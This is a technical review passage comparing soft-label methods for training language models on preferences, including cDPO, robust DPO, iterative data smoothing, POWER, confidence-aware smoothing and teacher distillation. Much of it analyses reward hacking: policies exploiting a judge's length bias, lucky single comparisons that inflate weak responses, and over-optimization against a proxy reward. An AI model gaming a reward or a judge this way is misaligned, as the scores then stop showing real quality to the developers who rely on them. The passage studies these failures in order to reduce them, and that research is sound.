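A soft label can mean that judges disagree, or that the recorded label may simply be wrong. If labels are wrong, a developer might want to recover the preference behind them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has been flipped at random with a known probability ε. With L(d) = −log σ(d), they compare two losses:

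cDPO: (1 − ε)·L(d) + ε·L(−d)
robust DPO: [(1 − ε)·L(d) − ε·L(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO subtracts the loss for the opposite label, whereas cDPO adds it. The robust loss, averaged over the random label flips, provably equals the DPO loss on the clean labels.

The two methods move predictions in opposite directions. Suppose 80% of judges prefer one response and 10% of labels are flipped, so the recorded share is 74%. With many labels for the pair, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the losses are lowest at these values:

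| Loss | Predicted preference | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 10.5 nats |
| cDPO | 69% | 8.1 nats |
| Robust DPO | 80% | 13.9 nats |

When 10% of labels are flipped at random, smoothing in effect adds a second round of random flips, as if 18% of the labels were wrong. Robust DPO removes the effect of the flips, but it multiplies the variance of a pair's loss by 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, or by 1.56 at 10%. Smoothing reduces the variance. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, or 25 times as many with 40% noise.

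Most pairs have only one label, and there the correction becomes extreme. Smoothing adds a penalty of ε·d to the hard-label loss, as shown earlier, while the same algebra turns the robust loss into

L(d) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]·d

The correction therefore lowers the loss further as the margin grows. L(d) approaches zero while this reduction keeps increasing, so the robust loss has no lower bound. This happens whenever a network can rank all its training pairs correctly, because it can then widen every margin at once. With ε = 0.1, the gradient weight never falls below 0.125, and under gradient descent with small steps, an unconstrained margin grows from 0 to 6 about 13 times as fast as under DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the network's outputs are bounded, which prevents the loss from falling indefinitely. In practice, a developer has to rely on early stopping or another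 form of regularization.

An alternative correction avoids the unbounded loss. It uses the likelihood of the noisy label itself:

−log[(1 − ε)·σ(d) + ε·σ(−d)]

Chowdhury and colleagues start from this loss, derive cDPO as an upper bound on it, and then set both aside as biased. The likelihood loss is biased in the sense that its average over flips differs from the clean loss, but in the example above its minimum is also at 80%. For a single label, it never falls below 0.105. It also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy, because they have probably been flipped. At a margin of −4, its weight is 0.12, compared with 0.98 for DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues do not include the likelihood loss in their experiments.

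In *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020), Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that smoothing was competitive with loss correction for image classification with noisy labels, even though they acknowledged that smoothing amounts to adding noise. They also found that smoothing the teacher's labels helped distillation when the labels were noisy, whereas Müller and colleagues had reported that it hurt distillation when the labels were clean. Smoothing probably helps because it makes a network less likely to memorize wrong labels, which can matter more than having an unbiased loss. Whether the same holds for preference pairs is an empirical question.

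### Tests with noisy preferences

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the methods on film reviews. GPT-2 large, a small language model, continued the opening of a review, and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the result was. They flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. They also trained reward models with the same three losses and used PPO to tune policies on them. The table shows the average true reward at the end of training.

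| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels, smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noisy labels, correction | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Correction earned the highest reward under both DPO and PPO. Smoothing lowered the reward under DPO but raised it under PPO, a difference the paper does not discuss. The PPO result adds a fourth test of policies tuned on softened reward models to the three described earlier. Because it isolates smoothing and uses ordinary binary labels, it is useful evidence that smoothing can help reinforcement learning when labels are very noisy.

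However, the task suits extreme policies. The clean labels always favoured the higher-scoring review, so the correct preference probability was 100% and larger margins were always better. If cDPO used an ε of 0.4, its optimal prediction was only 52%. A policy that produced repetitive praise would have scored well, because the sentiment classifier was the only measure of quality. The experiment therefore tests resistance to wrong labels and cannot detect reward hacking. Training lasted only 1.6 passes over the data, which limited how far the robust loss could inflate the margins.

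The second test used Anthropic's comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, without added noise. The table shows the improvement in win rate over the starting policy. Llama 2 13B judged GPT-2's responses, and GPT-4 judged Llama 2 7B's.

| Method | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

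Smoothing again did worse than hard labels. But the experiment used ε = 0.1 for both robust DPO and cDPO because that value worked best for robust DPO. It is also unclear whether robust DPO did better because it corrected for label errors or because it increased the gradient on every pair. Comparing it with DPO at several values of β and several training lengths would help separate the two explanations.

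Real preference data are noisy enough for the question to matter. *ROPO* (2024) cites noise rates of 20% to 40% across many datasets, and earlier work in which a 10% increase in noise reduced DPO's win rate by as much as 30%. *RE-PO* (2026) attributes the noise to ordinary mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile annotators. These errors vary with the annotator, and probably with how hard the pair is to judge, so a single flip rate describes them only crudely.

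DPO can nevertheless tolerate a great deal of noise on some data. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of training steps. They assume that the responses are single tokens and that prompts with opposite preferences form two clusters in the model's features. If the clusters are well separated, the error on new pairs stays near zero as long as the flip rate is below

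½ − C·√(log N/N)

where N is the number of comparisons and C depends on how tight the clusters are. The square root falls from 0.083 for 1,000 comparisons to 0.011 for 100,000, so with enough data almost any flip rate below one half is harmless. When the clusters overlap, far more data are needed. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B fitted this pattern.

Early in training, the choice of loss also matters less than it appears to. When the margin is zero and ε = 0.1, every pair gets a weight of 0.5 under DPO, 0.4 under cDPO and 0.625 under robust DPO. The first step therefore goes in the same direction under all three losses and differs only in size. The directions start to differ once some margins are much wider than others.

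Results on standard benchmarks fit this. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A method they call robust DPO beat DPO by 0.4 to 1.8 points in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, about the size of the standard errors. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, it gained 1.7 points with one model and 10.9 with another, but lost about one point with each of the other two. However, the formula they print for robust DPO has a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus, which makes it cDPO. If they trained with the printed formula, these results are evidence that constant smoothing does little harm and may help slightly. If they used the original, the results show a similarly small benefit from correction.

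### Graded labels from an AI judge

Furuta and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of hard and soft labels in DPO. They tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. They asked PaLM 2-L which response in each pair was better and used the probabilities it gave the two responses, averaged over both orders, as soft labels. For standard DPO, they rounded these to hard labels.

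In the existing datasets, most of these labels were close to 0.5 or 1. To get more labels in between, they created new pairs by matching a response from PaLM 2-L with a good one from the dataset. One of the resulting datasets, Plasma Plan, has about 60,000 pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. They also made two more versions of it, one without labels of 0.8 or above and one in which weak preferences are the most common.

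PaLM 2-L also judged the results, by comparing the tuned policies' responses with GPT-4's. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response.

| Dataset | Before tuning | DPO | cDPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, no labels above 0.8 | 24.5% | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, mostly weak labels | 24.5% | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |
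| Anthropic Helpful | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

On Plasma Plan, cDPO's win rate against GPT-4's responses was about 30 percentage points lower than DPO's. Win rate overstates the difference, because it counts a 51% preference as a full win. Averaging PaLM 2-L's preference probabilities instead gives 54.3% for DPO, 45.5% for cDPO and 55.9% for geometric DPO. Against PaLM 2-L's responses, cDPO won 76.0% of the comparisons and DPO won 83.2%.

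cDPO trailed DPO mainly on the planning data. On the two Anthropic datasets and the summaries, it was within two points of DPO. When one policy was trained on the helpful and harmless data together, cDPO beat DPO by 1.2 points on helpfulness and 2.1 on harmlessness, measured against PaLM 2-L's responses. Preferences conflict in the combined data, and DPO's unlimited margins may do more damage there. Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters produced the same ranking on Plasma Plan, with cDPO about five to seven points behind DPO on the original version of the dataset.

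Soft labels did not have the same effect in IPO. On Plasma Plan, hard-label IPO beat GPT-4 in 31.5% of comparisons, soft IPO in 30.4% and a geometric version in 31.8%. All three were far behind DPO on this dataset, though IPO did better than DPO on the helpful data. Values of β may not be comparable between IPO papers, because Furuta and colleagues' formula multiplies the gap by β before subtracting 1/(2β), while the original IPO loss does not multiply the gap.

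They also tested robustness by flipping labels on Plasma Plan. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L fell from 83.2% to 79.6%, cDPO's from 76.0% to 70.6%, and geometric DPO's from 85.5% to 81.1%. Geometric DPO still had the highest win rate, but both soft-label methods lost slightly more than DPO did. The small losses suggest that the planning data are well separated in the sense Im and Li describe.

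### Objective mismatch

The tuned policies also served as preference models, using the implicit reward to pick the better of two plans. On pairs like those in training, with one human plan and one from PaLM 2-L, every method's choices largely matched PaLM 2-L's labels. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on these pairs to 61.6% when GPT-4 plans replaced the human ones, and to 66.3% with GPT-3.5 plans. cDPO had the highest average accuracy across the three sets, and geometric DPO's average fell between those of DPO and cDPO.

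This is among the best evidence that soft labels can improve scores on unfamiliar responses, which is where reward hacking begins. But PaLM 2-L supplied both the training and test labels, and its plans appeared in every pair, so part of the gain may come from matching PaLM 2-L's labels more closely, as in distillation.

The best preference model wrote the worst plans, which Furuta and colleagues attribute to an objective mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. They illustrate this with a 100-action bandit problem in which higher-numbered actions earn more reward and the training data cluster around actions 20 and 70. They fit a reward r with each loss, then compute the policy as the data distribution times e^r. With cDPO, the policy's most probable action has a low reward, because the data contain many such actions. DPO and geometric DPO exaggerate the differences in reward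 and so favour better actions.

The example depends on the choice of β. Suppose a starting policy gives a weak response 75% of the time and a better one 25% of the time, and 73% of judges prefer the better one. With β = 1, training on an accurate reward model raises the better response's probability to 47%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option, would still return the weak response. With β = 0.5, the probability rises to 71%, and greedy decoding returns the better response. The rewards are equally accurate in both cases. DPO and geometric DPO get a similar result in the bandit by inflating the rewards, which has much the same effect as lowering β.

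The language model experiments used β = 0.1. At that setting, a label of 0.75 makes the odds 59,000 times more favourable to the winner if training reaches its target. Over a plan of 100 tokens, this gap of 11 nats averages about 0.11 nats per token, which would change a greedy choice only where two tokens were almost equally likely. A policy that stops at this target may keep much of its original wording. DPO widens the gap further, and greedy decoding makes the difference between the two policies more visible. Furuta and colleagues generated all the test responses greedily, so the experiments do not show how cDPO compares when a model samples its responses, as chat assistants often do.

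Differences in β also make the comparison with cDPO less fair. On the planning and Anthropic data, geometric DPO used β = 0.3, while DPO and cDPO used 0.1. The larger value compensates for the factor 2p − 1. At β = 0.3, a pair with a label of 0.67 has about the same effective β as in DPO, and a pair with a label of 0.95 has one nearly three times as large. Furuta and colleagues tried several values on Plasma Plan and found that DPO did best at 0.1 and geometric DPO at 0.3, so tuning cannot easily explain geometric DPO's lead over DPO. They don't report a similar search for cDPO. Halving β would double all of cDPO's target gaps, so the obvious next experiment is to rerun it with a smaller β to see whether it had stopped too early. On the Reddit summaries, where all three methods used β = 0.5, geometric DPO led both by about two points or less.

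The choice of judge is a more serious problem for assessing reward hacking. PaLM 2-L provided the training labels, compared the final responses and helped to select the checkpoints. A policy that learned to exploit PaLM 2-L's preferences would get a higher win rate, and the experiments could not distinguish this from better writing. In the terms of Gao and colleagues' study, the proxy and the gold reward are the same model. PaLM 2-L agreed with human judges on 81.3% of a sample of plans, but those plans came from PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, neither of which had been tuned to the judge's preferences.

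The few published examples give some reason to suspect that length affected the win rates. For the goal of collecting dirty laundry, the cDPO plan had 3 steps, the DPO plan had 6, and the geometric DPO plan had 7, including securing the lid of the basket. For accepting an online survey task, the plans had 6, 8 and 11 steps, respectively. The methods rank in the same order by plan length as by win rate, and the judge's instructions asked for complete and informative plans. Two examples prove little, and longer plans may well be better. But the reported win rates are not adjusted for length, and the rule for choosing checkpoints took into account that responses could grow past the output limit.

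There is therefore good evidence that geometric DPO produces responses preferred by the judge that labelled its data, and some evidence that cDPO better predicts that judge's preferences on unfamiliar text. To find out which method leads to less reward hacking, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with human judges or an unrelated model, tune β separately for each method, and plot quality against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

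## Labels softened where comparisons are few

Constant smoothing softens every label by the same amount, whether one judgment or a thousand support it. Several methods instead use the model's own predictions during training to decide how much to soften each label. The most promising ones can correct a ranking that rests on a single unlucky judgment, and small experiments suggest that they delay over-optimization. But they do little to correct a mistake that many judges share, and they can make it worse.

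### Labels that follow the model

Zhu and colleagues call their method iterative data smoothing. It trains a reward model in a loop:

1. Give every recorded winner a hard label, y = 1.
2. Train the reward model for one pass over the comparisons with the current labels.
3. Move each label towards σ(d), the probability that the model now gives the recorded winner: new y = (1 − γ)·y + γ·σ(d).
4. Return to step 2 until the rewards settle.

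The label rate γ sets how far the labels move after each pass. Zhu and colleagues used γ = 0.7 with language models. If the model gives a recorded winner a probability of 0.6 after every pass, the winner's label falls from 1 to 0.72, then 0.64, then 0.61. If the probability is 0.98 instead, the label never falls below 0.98.

The amount of data matters because it affects how fast rewards change but not how fast labels do. Suppose each response has its own separate reward. Each comparison of a pair then updates its margin once per pass, while labels change at the same rate for all pairs. If a pair has many comparisons, the win rate predicted from its margin reaches the observed share of wins before the labels have changed much, and after that the labels and the prediction agree. The label of a pair with a single comparison falls towards one half while the margin is still close to zero, which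 leaves little gradient to increase the margin.

A short calculation shows where this process ends. The margin rises in proportion to the gap between the pair's average label and σ(d), and the average label falls in proportion to the same gap. The total rise in the margin is therefore a fixed multiple k of the total fall in the average label. If the margin starts at zero and a share p of the comparisons favours one response, the process stops at

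d = k · (p − σ(d))

where k is the number of comparisons of the pair, multiplied by the speed at which one comparison moves the margin and divided by the speed of the labels. The table assumes that one comparison moves the margin at a tenth of the labels' speed, and that the pair shares no responses with other pairs.

| Comparisons of the pair | Final margin, 73% agree | Final margin, all agree | Constant smoothing, ε = 0.1, all agree |
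|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 3.36 | 2.20 |

The same margins minimize the hard-label loss plus an L2 penalty that applies once per pair, however many comparisons the pair has. Iterative data smoothing therefore has much the same effect as the L2 penalty that corrected the ranking in the three-arm example.

In that example, the thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2 quickly raise arm 1's learned reward by about half a point and lower arm 2's by as much. Arm 3's learned reward hardly moves from zero, so arm 1 leads it by about half a point even if arm 3 won their only comparison. With β = 1, the tuned policy earns an average true reward of about 0.51, compared with 0.10 under constant smoothing. With β = 0.1, it earns 0.99, because arm 1 has the highest learned reward.

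If the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues print runs until nothing changes, it stops at the margins in the table. They prove that the method instead makes all rewards equal, which would make it essential to stop in time, but their proof uses a different update. Suppose the model predicts that arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.73. In the printed algorithm, every label for the pair moves towards 0.73 for arm 1, whichever arm won. In the proof, the labels of comparisons that arm 2 won move towards 0.27 for arm 1, which lowers the average until the arms tie.

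### Tests against a simulated true reward

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and replaced the human labels with winners sampled from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the relabeled comparisons.

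With hard labels, the loss on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes over the data, whereas with iterative data smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off. Zhu and colleagues then used PPO to tune a 125-million-parameter policy on each reward model, taken from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the hard-label reward models, but with the smoothed ones it was still growing when training ended. Training the reward models for too many passes cannot explain this difference, because both kinds came from their best checkpoints.

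They repeated the experiment on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The two kinds of reward model differed little in loss and accuracy, but the policies trained with them differed clearly in true reward. This is more direct evidence that softening labels reduces over-optimization than most studies of soft labels offer, because the experiments measured true reward throughout policy training.

The experiments support only limited conclusions. Zhu and colleagues reloaded the best checkpoint after each pass because a bad set of labels could otherwise damage the model, and this probably explains some of the steady decline in loss. The policy was tiny even by 2024 standards. The experiments did not include constant smoothing or an L2 penalty, either of which might have provided some of the same benefit. The simulated judges also erred only at random. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they address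 variance in the preference data and that bias may also contribute to over-optimization.

They also tried keeping the labels hard and giving less weight to comparisons where the model assigned the recorded winner a low probability. In theory, this version can converge to the true rewards with unlimited data. In preliminary tests it overfitted and did worse than the original, so good behaviour with unlimited data is weak evidence of how a method will perform when trained on one judgment per pair.

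### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

Pessimism, an older answer to the same problem, subtracts a multiple of each reward's uncertainty, like the uncertainty penalties described earlier. In the version that Zhu and colleagues describe, the uncertainty is the width of a confidence interval, which shrinks as a response appears in more comparisons. Its theory requires bounded rewards. When one comparison can produce an infinite estimate, subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite. In their simulations with 10 and 20 arms, which used only one random seed, the pessimistic method over-optimized as badly as hard labels did, while iterative data smoothing reached the best possible reward.

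Softening a label is a milder correction than pessimism because it lowers the reward of a response that won its few comparisons but also raises the reward of one that lost them. When each response has its own reward, starting at zero, this is usually enough to protect the policy. Each update raises one response's reward by as much as it lowers another's, so the best of the well-covered responses ends up above zero, while rarely compared ones stay near zero. But a neural network gives an unfamiliar response whatever reward its features imply, which may be high. Pessimism would still lower that reward if the uncertainty estimate were good, whereas a response that appears in no comparison has no label to soften.

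### POWER and dynamic labels

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) apply both ideas to training a policy directly on comparisons. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking that come from sparse data. In Type I, a poor response wins one of its few comparisons by luck, and the tuned policy produces it too often. In Type II, a good response loses by luck, and the policy unlearns something the starting model did well.

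DPO, IPO and two related methods suffer from both Type I and Type II reward hacking in constructed three-arm problems. The failures occur in at least about 10% of datasets, at any value of β for DPO, and reduce true reward by more than 0.15 points for Type I and 0.1 for Type II, on a scale from 0 to 1. Infinite margins do not cause the failures, because no response can become more than e times as likely as another in these problems. The KL penalty does not prevent them, because it depends on how far the policy moves from its starting point, not on how many comparisons support the move.

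Their answer to Type I is a pessimistic objective called POWER. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well, with a bonus for varied responses. In practice, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β[ log π(y_w)/|y_w| − log π(y_l)/|y_l| + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l| ] ) − ηβ · log π(y_w)/|y_w|

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens, η is a small weight, and β no longer multiplies a KL divergence. The last term keeps the preferred responses probable, and dividing by length discourages long answers.

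Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best policy that the data cover well by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor is about 22,000 when R is 5, so the guarantee is weak at realistic dataset sizes. POWER solves the Type I example but loses more than 0.2 points in the Type II example because its pessimism penalizes a good response that the data cover badly.

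Dynamic labels address Type II. At each step, a label moves towards the value at which its pair would stop changing the policy:

stationary label = (σ(d) − share of losses) / (share of wins − share of losses)

Suppose one response has won 80% of its comparisons with another. If the policy currently predicts 50%, the stationary label is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.5. If it predicts 80%, the stationary label is 1, so the label can stay hard. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the learned preference approaches the observed share of wins for well-covered pairs and stays close to the starting policy's preference for poorly covered ones. Their proof treats each pair separately and leaves out the pessimistic term, and no theorem covers the labels and that term together.

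With one comparison per pair, the shares are 1 and 0, and the stationary label is σ(d). The experiments appear to use this simplification, which makes the rule identical to iterative data smoothing, but the starting points differ. A reward model begins with no useful preferences, so a rare pair stays near a tie, whereas in a policy it stays near the preferences of the capable model the policy started from.

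### What the labels add to the objective

Rashidinejad and Tian tuned Llama 3 8B in four settings. In two, they trained the base model to follow instructions, then tuned it on existing comparisons, using about 7,000 from HelpSteer2 or 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the other two, they started with Meta's chat version, had it write several responses to each prompt, and used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

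| Setting | DPO | cDPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base model | 18.5% | 19.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, chat model | 40.9% | 42.3% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base model | 22.5% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, chat model | 44.2% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

The headline gain of 13 points over DPO comes from the first row, and 11 of those points come from the POWER objective. Dynamic labels add 2.0 to 3.6 points in every row, and 1.3 to 3.5 points on Arena-Hard. In the second and third rows, the labels add more than the objective does. Constant smoothing raises or lowers DPO's result by at most 1.5 points, even though Rashidinejad and Tian searched over several values of both ε and β for cDPO.

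Why the labels help is less clear. In the chat-model settings, ArmoRM chose the winners by score, so the labels cannot reflect chance disagreement among judges. Dynamic labels still helped there about as much as with the existing comparisons. They may restrain training more generally, which ran for two to five passes in the selected configurations. Adding them to plain DPO would help separate these explanations, but the main results don't include that test.

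Win rates alone are also weak evidence about reward hacking, and Rashidinejad and Tian check other abilities as well. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, DPO reduced the HelpSteer2 base model's score from 37.1% to 32.5%, while POWER with dynamic labels maintained or improved mathematical performance in all four settings. Constant smoothing also prevented the drop, scoring 37.9%. None of the results measure quality as the policy moves further from its starting point, so they cannot show whether dynamic labels delay over-optimization or mainly improve the policy early on.

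### Smoothing by the rate of contradiction

A different approach sets the amount of smoothing by how often labels turn out to be surprising. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, begin with the gradient from a single judgment. Hard labels give the right gradient on average but a noisy one. A label of one half removes the noise and all the information with it. If a share q of judges prefers one response, the expected squared error of the gradient is smallest at

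ε = 2q(1 − q)

This gives an ε of 0 (no smoothing) for a unanimous preference, 0.18 when 90% of judges agree, 0.42 when 70% agree and 0.5 for a tie. The result applies to one judgment at a time, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to extend to larger batches. Since more data reduces noise but not bias, the best ε for a batch should be smaller.

Nobody knows q for an individual pair, so their method, confidence-aware label smoothing, groups pairs by how confident the model is. If the model has predicted 1,000 pairs with about 80% confidence and the recorded labels contradict 250 of those predictions, later pairs in that group get ε = 0.25. The counts use predictions that training already computes. During the first pass they are also a fair test, because the model predicts each pair before training on it. On later passes, a model that has memorized some labels will contradict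 them less often, so the smoothing will weaken when it is most useful.

This method responds to ambiguity and not to the number of comparisons. A thousand judgments that split 70 to 30 get heavy smoothing, although they establish the split quite precisely. With unlimited data, a true preference p above one half ends up as

p² + (1 − p)²

so 90% becomes 82%, 70% becomes 58% and 60% becomes 52%. In terms of margins, the near tie loses about four fifths of its strength and the 90% preference less than a third. Constant smoothing does the reverse and shrinks clear preferences most. Confidence-aware smoothing is therefore cautious about disputed preferences, whereas pessimism is cautious about poorly covered responses. Huang and colleagues themselves list sparse data as a case in which confidence is hard to estimate.

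They tuned models of 7 and 15 billion parameters with DPO. Both GPT-4 and ArmoRM preferred responses from the models trained with confidence-aware smoothing to those from the baselines. The method also beat constant smoothing, and its initial value of ε made little difference. These results suggest that adapting ε is better than fixing it, at least for judged quality. The experiments did not measure over-optimization.

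### A Bayesian reward model

A Bayesian approach treats the preference probability as uncertain. If it starts by assuming that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the estimate is 2/3 after one judgment and (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n unanimous judgments. The margin is 0.69 for one judgment and 6.9 for a thousand. A label that followed this rule would be softened more when there is less evidence about the pair.

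Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model whose loss leads to the same formula, though n has a different meaning. Their model reads N example comparisons before it scores a response, so that a user can show it which preferences to apply. It gives each response a utility u and a confidence s. For each pair of responses, these values determine a Beta distribution over the possible preference probabilities. The utilities set its mean, σ(u_w − u_l), and the confidences set how narrow it is. The loss rewards a high probability for the recorded winner and adds a penalty with weight λ/N for moving away from the uniform distribution.

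Unlike the hard-label loss, this one has a finite optimum. The best mean for a pair is

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

which is a soft label with ε = 1/(2 + N/λ). With λ = 0.1, one example gives ε = 0.083 and an optimal margin of 2.40, while 16 examples give ε = 0.006 and a margin of 5.08. But N counts the examples in the prompt, which involve other responses, and not the judgments of the pair in question. At a given N, all pairs get the same ε, whether their preference is typical or rests on one odd judgment. As protection against rare errors, the loss therefore has the same limits as constant smoothing.

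An ablation by Hong and colleagues fits this reading. They reversed a fraction of the examples and measured how closely the model followed the mixture on new pairs about safety. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.14 with a fixed penalty and 0.10 with a penalty that shrinks as N grows. With four examples, the fixed penalty did better than the shrinking one, at 0.20 against 0.24. Most of the gain over the ordinary loss came from having a finite target, which both penalties provide.

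They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. It scored 53.8% on the MATH500 test when trained with their reward model, compared with 51.4% with a Bradley-Terry model and 50.4% with an exact check of the answers. The lead over the Bradley-Terry model is 12 problems out of 500, and the two reward models were based on different language models. A softer version, with λ = 0.5, reached only 50.2%. The argument that this method prevents over-optimization relies on the finite optimum, which concerns the training pairs, not the unusual responses that a policy finds.

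The reward for policy training multiplies each response's utility by a positive function of its confidence. This resembles pessimism when the utility is positive, because lower confidence reduces the reward, but lower confidence raises the reward when the utility is negative. The loss depends only on differences between utilities, so their zero point is arbitrary, yet adding a constant to every utility could change which response earns the highest reward.

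### A bias repeated across many comparisons

All these methods target preferences that are rare, disputed or hard to predict, and a systematic bias is none of these. Suppose that judges choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, in thousands of comparisons. With this much data, iterative data smoothing and dynamic labels leave a margin close to the full 0.85. Confidence-aware smoothing reduces the margin to 0.32, but it does the same to the margin for a 70% preference for correct answers. The Bayesian loss also softens both preferences equally. Pessimism would not help either, because the confidence interval would be narrow.

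Real datasets make this problem worse because most pairs have only one comparison. The methods that update labels depend on how quickly the network learns to predict a label, not on how many similar comparisons exist. A network may learn a simple cue such as length before it learns to spot a subtle error. The label for a common bias then stays hard, while the label for a real but unusual difference in quality softens.

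Updating the labels can remove the evidence against a bias. Suppose a judge prefers a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one, but the reward model gives the long answer an 80% chance of winning. With γ = 0.7, the short answer's label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 after one pass, and the next pass trains the model to prefer the wrong answer. The same update also corrects a judgment that was wrong by chance, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

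Random variation in judgments is therefore probably not the root cause of over-optimization, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues suggest. The policies in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments over-optimized even though the gold model's labels contained no random errors. Sparse coverage can still mislead a reward model in that setting, but handling noisy labels more carefully would not have removed the problem. POWER discourages excessive length by dividing by |y| in its objective, not through its dynamic labels. That correction works because its designers already knew that length was a problem.

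## Soft targets taken from a teacher model

Developers can soften each label according to a teacher model's estimate of how strong the preference is, rather than by a fixed amount or according to the trained model's own predictions. In a controlled test with biased data, policies trained this way earned more true reward than policies trained with DPO or IPO. But a student that matches its teacher also learns the teacher's errors, and in one recent study a policy trained on a teacher's probabilities ended up repeating itself endlessly.

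### Matching a reward model's scores

A reward model can serve as the teacher. If it scores one response 2 points above another, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a soft label of 0.88, which a policy can learn from through the cDPO loss. Fisch and colleagues match the scores directly. For any pair of responses, their loss is

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − d]²

where r is the teacher's reward and d is the policy's implicit reward margin for the same pair. The loss reaches zero when the two agree, so at β = 0.1 a difference of 2 points leads to a log-ratio gap of 20 nats. Nobody has to label the pair, and developers can compute all the teacher's scores once, before training starts.

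IPO is the special case in which the target difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses is the same for every pair. These targets can be inconsistent. If y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₁ beats y₃, no set of rewards can meet all three targets, because the difference between y₁ and y₃ must equal the sum of the other two. Fisch and colleagues prove that adding the third comparison in IPO shrinks the difference between the best and worst responses from 2 times the target to 1.33 times, even though that comparison confirms the ranking. Constant smoothing sets equally inconsistent targets. A teacher model's targets are always consistent because they are differences between scores, and each response has a single score.

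For a single pair, the squared loss and the soft-label loss are both lowest when the student's margin matches the teacher's, but they weigh errors differently. Suppose the teacher's margin is 6 and the student's is 3 on one pair, and the teacher's is 1 and the student's is −2 on another. The squared loss has the same gradient with respect to the student's margin on both pairs. The soft-label loss has a gradient about 14 times as large on the second pair, where the student reverses the teacher's ranking, because probabilities hardly change between margins of 3 and 6. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that the squared loss has no clear statistical justification, and distils the teacher's preference probabilities instead. Using probabilities may also be safer when the teacher's most extreme scores are its least reliable.

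Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing their loss gives the same policy as KL-regularized reinforcement learning on the same reward if the training pairs cover every possible response. The optimal reinforcement learning policy has an implicit margin equal to the teacher's reward difference for every pair, so its loss is zero. Conversely, zero loss on every pair fixes the ratio between any two response probabilities, and since the probabilities must sum to one, only one policy can have zero loss.

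Distillation can cover responses that the preference data leaves out, which softer labels alone cannot do. In the earlier example, no comparison included y₃, so the DPO loss did not constrain that response's probability, however soft the labels were. A developer using distillation can pair y₃ with y₁ and train on the difference between the teacher's scores. In practice, there are far too many possible responses to cover, and Fisch and colleagues suggest reusing the original preference pairs.

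The equivalence also limits how much distillation can reduce reward hacking. If the training pairs cover all possible responses, the student becomes the optimal policy for the teacher's reward, including its errors, just as it would under ideal reinforcement learning. If training uses only the original pairs, the teacher's scores are probably more reliable, but the loss doesn't determine how the policy treats other responses.

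### Pessimism over several reward models

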